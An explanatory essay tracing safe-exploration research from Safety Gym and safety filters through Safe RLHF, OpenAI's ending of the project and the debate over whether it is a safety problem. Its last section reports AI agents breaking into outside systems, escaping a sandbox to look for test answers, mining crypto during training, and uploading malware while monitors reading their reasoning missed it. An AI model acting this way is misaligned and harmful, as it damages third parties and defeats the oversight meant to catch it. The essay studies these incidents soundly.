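Researchers who study safety filters still treat harm during training as a main result. A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it could lead to an accident. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter, which replaces actions only when it has to, keeps every training episode safe without reducing final performance. The agent can still learn the best safe policy because that policy never proposes an action the filter would replace.

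They tested the idea on Safety-Gymnasium's Car robot with two kinds of filter. At every step, the more reliable one simulates the proposed action, followed by a fallback policy that tries to bring the car safely to a stop. If the car can stop in time, the filter allows the action, and otherwise it applies the fallback. Every action it allows leaves the car still able to stop, so the same check works at the next step. Over five seeds in each of two tasks, the car with this filter had no violations during training, and its returns matched or exceeded those of CPO and of an agent without a filter. The other filter uses a neural network to check whether the car's state is safe. It let some violations through, but fewer than either comparison method had.

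Zero violations is far better than any method managed in 2019, but the conditions were much easier. The walls and the four pillars stayed in place between episodes, whereas Safety Gym rearranges its arena each time. A stopped car is also safe only if nothing else can drive into it, and Safety Gym's moving gremlins could. Above all, Oh and colleagues learned the fallback policy in a simulator beforehand, and the look-ahead filter needs a simulator at every step. The filter therefore does not yet work for the systems that had worried Ray and colleagues, which are too complex to simulate well.

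### From robots to language models

The Peking University group also applied constrained RL to language models in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Five of the paper's eight authors also worked on Safety-Gymnasium. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a language model with a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. An annotator who has to give one overall verdict must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

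Dai and colleagues collected separate comparisons of helpfulness and harm. They trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. Then they applied the Lagrangian method to the constrained problem from Safety Gym, with the language model as the policy, its answers as the actions and a limit on the average cost.

They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful. Ji and colleagues cite the work as evidence that safe RL can reduce the toxicity of language models.

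Ray and colleagues had left learning a cost function from human judgements to future work, and Safe RLHF did this using pairs of answers instead of clips of a robot. It also gave some support to their view that people can usefully state the "dos" and the "don'ts" separately. The old objection about misspecified costs also applies to a learned cost model. Safe exploration is barely relevant here, because harmful answers the model produces during training stay on the developers' computers.

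## Why OpenAI stopped and safe exploration lost its place in AI safety

In November 2019 OpenAI was hiring people to work on safe exploration. It wanted them to improve scores on the Safety Gym environments, study how safe behaviour carries over to new tasks and conditions, and find ways to combine constraints with goals learned from human preferences. Stooke and colleagues raised the scores in 2020, and a group at Peking University combined constraints with human preferences in 2023. By then OpenAI seems to have stopped working on safe exploration.

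### The end of the project

OpenAI once had a team for safe exploration. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, dated spring 2021, Achiam told Alex Ray, Christy Dennison, Ethan Knight and Adam Stooke that he was proud of what they had done together "on the Safe Exploration team at OpenAI". His use of the past tense suggests that the team had already broken up, but he gave no date.

The code doesn't establish the timing either. OpenAI's README opens with the status "Archive" and a warning to expect no updates. A 2024 copy of the project's GitHub record shows 16 open issues and a last change in April 2023, but not when OpenAI added the label. Further down, the README has a note that requests for camera-vision features will get low priority, so someone at OpenAI once expected to handle such requests.

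No known OpenAI document gives a reason for stopping. The closest is the last chapter of the thesis, where Achiam, one of Safety Gym's main developers, assessed its uses. He thought it useful for checking whether a learning algorithm is well designed and well implemented. He called it "not useful" for judging whether a real system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are crude versions of those in robotics and do not represent the dangers of AI in other fields. OpenAI had hoped in 2019 that developers and governments would one day use safety scores as standards, but less than two years later Achiam was warning against using Safety Gym that way.

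Achiam's wider complaint was that most AI safety researchers, in his experience, knew little about how engineers in other fields manage hazards. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers identify the conditions likely to lead to harm, set requirements for controlling them, and hold safety reviews throughout a system's life. They also treat safety as a property of the whole system, since parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Achiam wanted AI safety researchers to build tests and data for particular uses of AI, with standard procedures for finding hazards. He still supported constraints, which he saw as a partial step towards engineering practice. He did not say why the team had ended, so any account of the causes is an inference.

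Staff departures are an obvious possible reason OpenAI stopped. Amodei, who had helped define the problem in 2016, left to co-found Anthropic, the AI company he now runs (Smith, 2025, in *Fortune*). But Achiam stayed at OpenAI for more than six years after Safety Gym's release. From September 2024 he led a team that promoted the company's stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. OpenAI later dissolved the team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam writes in *About Me* that he next became chief futurist, in February 2026, and describes his research as mostly about safe exploration.

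Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI and gave no specific reason, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*. The article describes his exit as one of a series of departures by safety staff, which unnamed industry observers linked to OpenAI's turn towards commercial products. They may be right about 2026, but Achiam left far too late for his exit to explain what happened to Safety Gym. Losing Amodei could have weakened the project, but OpenAI still had Achiam, who knew how to continue it.

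### The dispute over whether it was a safety problem

In the winter after the release, researchers argued online about whether safe exploration belonged to AI safety. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, began with the usual definition in machine learning, that the agent should not make mistakes, even by accident. He asked from whose point of view something counts as an accident.

If an accident is any failure that the engineers outside the system didn't intend, the term covers most of AI safety. If it is anything the training signal scores badly, it includes every failure to cope with an unfamiliar situation, and safe exploration becomes the general problem of generalisation. Hubinger thought the most sensible definition was a failure that the agent itself didn't intend. Under that definition, a robot that hits a pillar while trying to reach its goal only needs to navigate better. Hubinger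 concluded that avoiding such mistakes was a capabilities problem, meaning that progress on it makes AI more powerful without improving its goals.

He still thought existing research on safe exploration was valuable, but that researchers had described it wrongly. He explained its value with a distinction between two kinds of exploration that he took from Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley. A Safety Gym robot that looks around for the next goal is exploring within an episode, because finding the goal brings reward before the episode ends. Exploration across episodes is meant to benefit later policies. For example, the training algorithm makes the robot try an unpromising route so that the next version of the network can learn from the result.

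An agent that maximises reward in the current episode has no reason to explore for the sake of later ones. Designers therefore have to add an incentive to explore, which can work against the current task. Hubinger saw work like Safety Gym as an attempt to make this kind of exploration less damaging. He thought this work mattered most for systems that learn while in use, where gathering data on car crashes could mean crashing a real car.

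Hubinger also wanted researchers to study a kind of exploration that Safety Gym does not cover, in which an agent tries to find out which goal its designers intended. Suppose an agent should reach the end of a maze but has learned to look for a green arrow instead. Exploring helps it find arrows faster, but it has no reason to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which is right. Better exploration would then make the agent more capable without correcting its goal.

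Shah defended the ordinary definition for the systems of the time. He argued that engineers who train a self-driving car want it never to collide, and can use what they know about driving to guide the training. Their point of view matters here, regardless of what the car's software might be said to intend. Shah pointed out that Safety Gym counts unsafe events over all of training. He said its algorithms aim to explore better, so that an agent that has hit a wall once does not forget and hit it again. But he agreed that the definition makes little sense for powerful AI, because it relies on an engineer outside the system. He also thought that preventing accidents had almost nothing to do with preventing an agent from deceiving or hurting people as it explores, and that the two problems should not share a name.

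Ray, who co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, largely accepted these points in the discussion. He expected the line between the two kinds of exploration to fade, because people learn without episodes and AI systems probably would too. He also doubted that accidents would remain a separate category. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but engineers also want to avoid movements that slowly wear the arm out, and many outcomes fall somewhere between the two in how undesirable they are.

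Ray cared about how quickly an agent learns to avoid such outcomes. He joked that, with current methods, an agent learns not to run into a wall "by running into a wall millions of times". He thought that, for now, anything that lets an agent learn from less data probably also makes its exploration safer, but that designers might later have to accept slower learning of other skills so that the agent learns safety faster.

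This supports much of Hubinger's argument. If learning efficiency and safety improve together, ordinary RL research will deliver much of the benefit, and a separate safety team has less to add. Still, an agent that now needs ten collisions to learn instead of a million has improved greatly but is unfit to learn next to people. As Shah's example of the engineers implies, reducing the last ten to zero takes prior knowledge of what is dangerous, which faster learning alone does not supply.

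There is no evidence that the exchange influenced OpenAI. It does show that few people who worried about powerful AI firmly supported the case for safe exploration. Shah, who defended the term, limited it to the systems of the day, and Ray warned that he held his predictions weakly.

### Language models, simulators and misaligned goals

The best-supported explanation is the move to language models. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model, in a paper that lists Amodei as its last author. By the following spring, Achiam was using a question-answering AI to illustrate the limits of constrained RL. He wrote that even the best constrained RL algorithm would not make such a system give reliable medical advice unless somebody first compiled correct medical data and a way to measure the answers. He credited GPT-3 as co-author of the final paragraph of his thesis. At least two of the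 three people who wrote the Safety Gym paper were working on language models or writing with them within about eighteen months of the release.

Language models also removed most of the original problem. A network that learns from a fixed collection of text does not act on anything during training, so it cannot cause damage through trial and error. RL from human feedback does involve trial and error, but the errors are only text on the developers' computers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere now had a technology that people were starting to use, and its failures had little to do with exploration. This would explain the decline across the field as well as at OpenAI. It explains less well why interest did not revive once developers began to use RL to train language models to use tools and run code.

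Ray and colleagues expected developers to start training agents directly in the real world, but the need for safe exploration has been slow to arrive. In 2025, Wagner and colleagues still left harm during training out of their scope. Specialists in safe RL would be unlikely to do that if robots routinely learned by trial and error among people, though their choice doesn't show how robot makers train their products. Slow demand could explain why nobody at OpenAI revived the project. It probably doesn't explain why the work ended, since the prediction was barely two years old by 2021.

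The growing concern with misaligned goals is harder to date. Leike and colleagues had already ranked faulty rewards above safe exploration in 2017, and OpenAI started Safety Gym anyway. In 2021, Achiam wrote that some researchers had concluded that because correct behaviour is hard to specify, the older engineering methods of specification were not worth trying. Few held this view outright, but he found weaker versions common and rejected them. His complaint is good evidence that many alignment researchers had little interest in explicit constraints. Their lack of interest better explains why the wider field did not take up OpenAI's proposal than why OpenAI dropped it.

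OpenAI's current recruiting gives some idea of what replaced this work. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a team that tries to make severe unintended outcomes less likely while keeping agents effective. This is close to the aim of constrained RL, but the advertisement mentions neither constraints nor safe exploration. One of the team's methods is to turn "real-world failures into training signals" so that similar incidents do not happen again. Under this method, agents are trained on failures that have already happened, which is the order of events Safety Gym's developers wanted to avoid. A single job advertisement is not a research agenda, though, and other teams may see things differently.

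### Agents that act on real systems

By 2026 language models were running code and using the internet for hours at a time, and several took unauthorised actions on real computers. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

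In a similar case at OpenAI, agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, during a security test and got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* reports that the agents had begun trying to escape in May and that the activity went undetected for a time. The damage disclosed so far was limited to several credentials and a small set of internal datasets. Saxe, whom Scientific American interviewed about the breach, thought the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

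The models in these incidents were taking tests and were not learning from what they did, so the incidents are not failures of safe exploration as OpenAI defined it in 2019. The closest match involves ROME, a language-model agent built by a team affiliated with Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reported that ROME had taken unauthorised actions with effects outside its sandbox during RL training. These actions were neither requested in the tasks nor needed to complete them. The developers first learned of them from a firewall, because their training measurements had given no warning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the developers then tightened the restrictions on the model.

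It is unclear how often this happens. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from RL training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about serious harm during training at one company, but the first pass checked only for internet access, and Anthropic had missed one of the four in an earlier, smaller search.

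Safety Gym also made the problem much easier than it was in these cases, because its simulator registers every unsafe step and so always gives the algorithm a correct cost. ROME's developers had no such signal for the behaviour that surprised them. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When the company's researchers later restarted the model from points in that episode and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real, its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the incident because the reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated too. A constrained RL algorithm that took its cost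 from monitors like these would have recorded no violation.

Anthropic attributed the four incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. They were more like the Safety Gym robot that drives through a hazard to reach the goal on the other side than like an agent with a secret aim. Ray's prediction about episodes also seems to hold here. If developers turn real failures into training data, a model's successors learn from accidents that happened outside any training run, which makes it hard to separate learning from use.

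Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it has since hardened its training and testing environments. Le360 reports that OpenAI responded to its own incident partly by slowing some RL training. Isolating a language model serves the same purpose as putting a barrier around the robot arm. Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic does not think a barrier is enough, and it says that Claude should behave properly when the other layers of defence fail.
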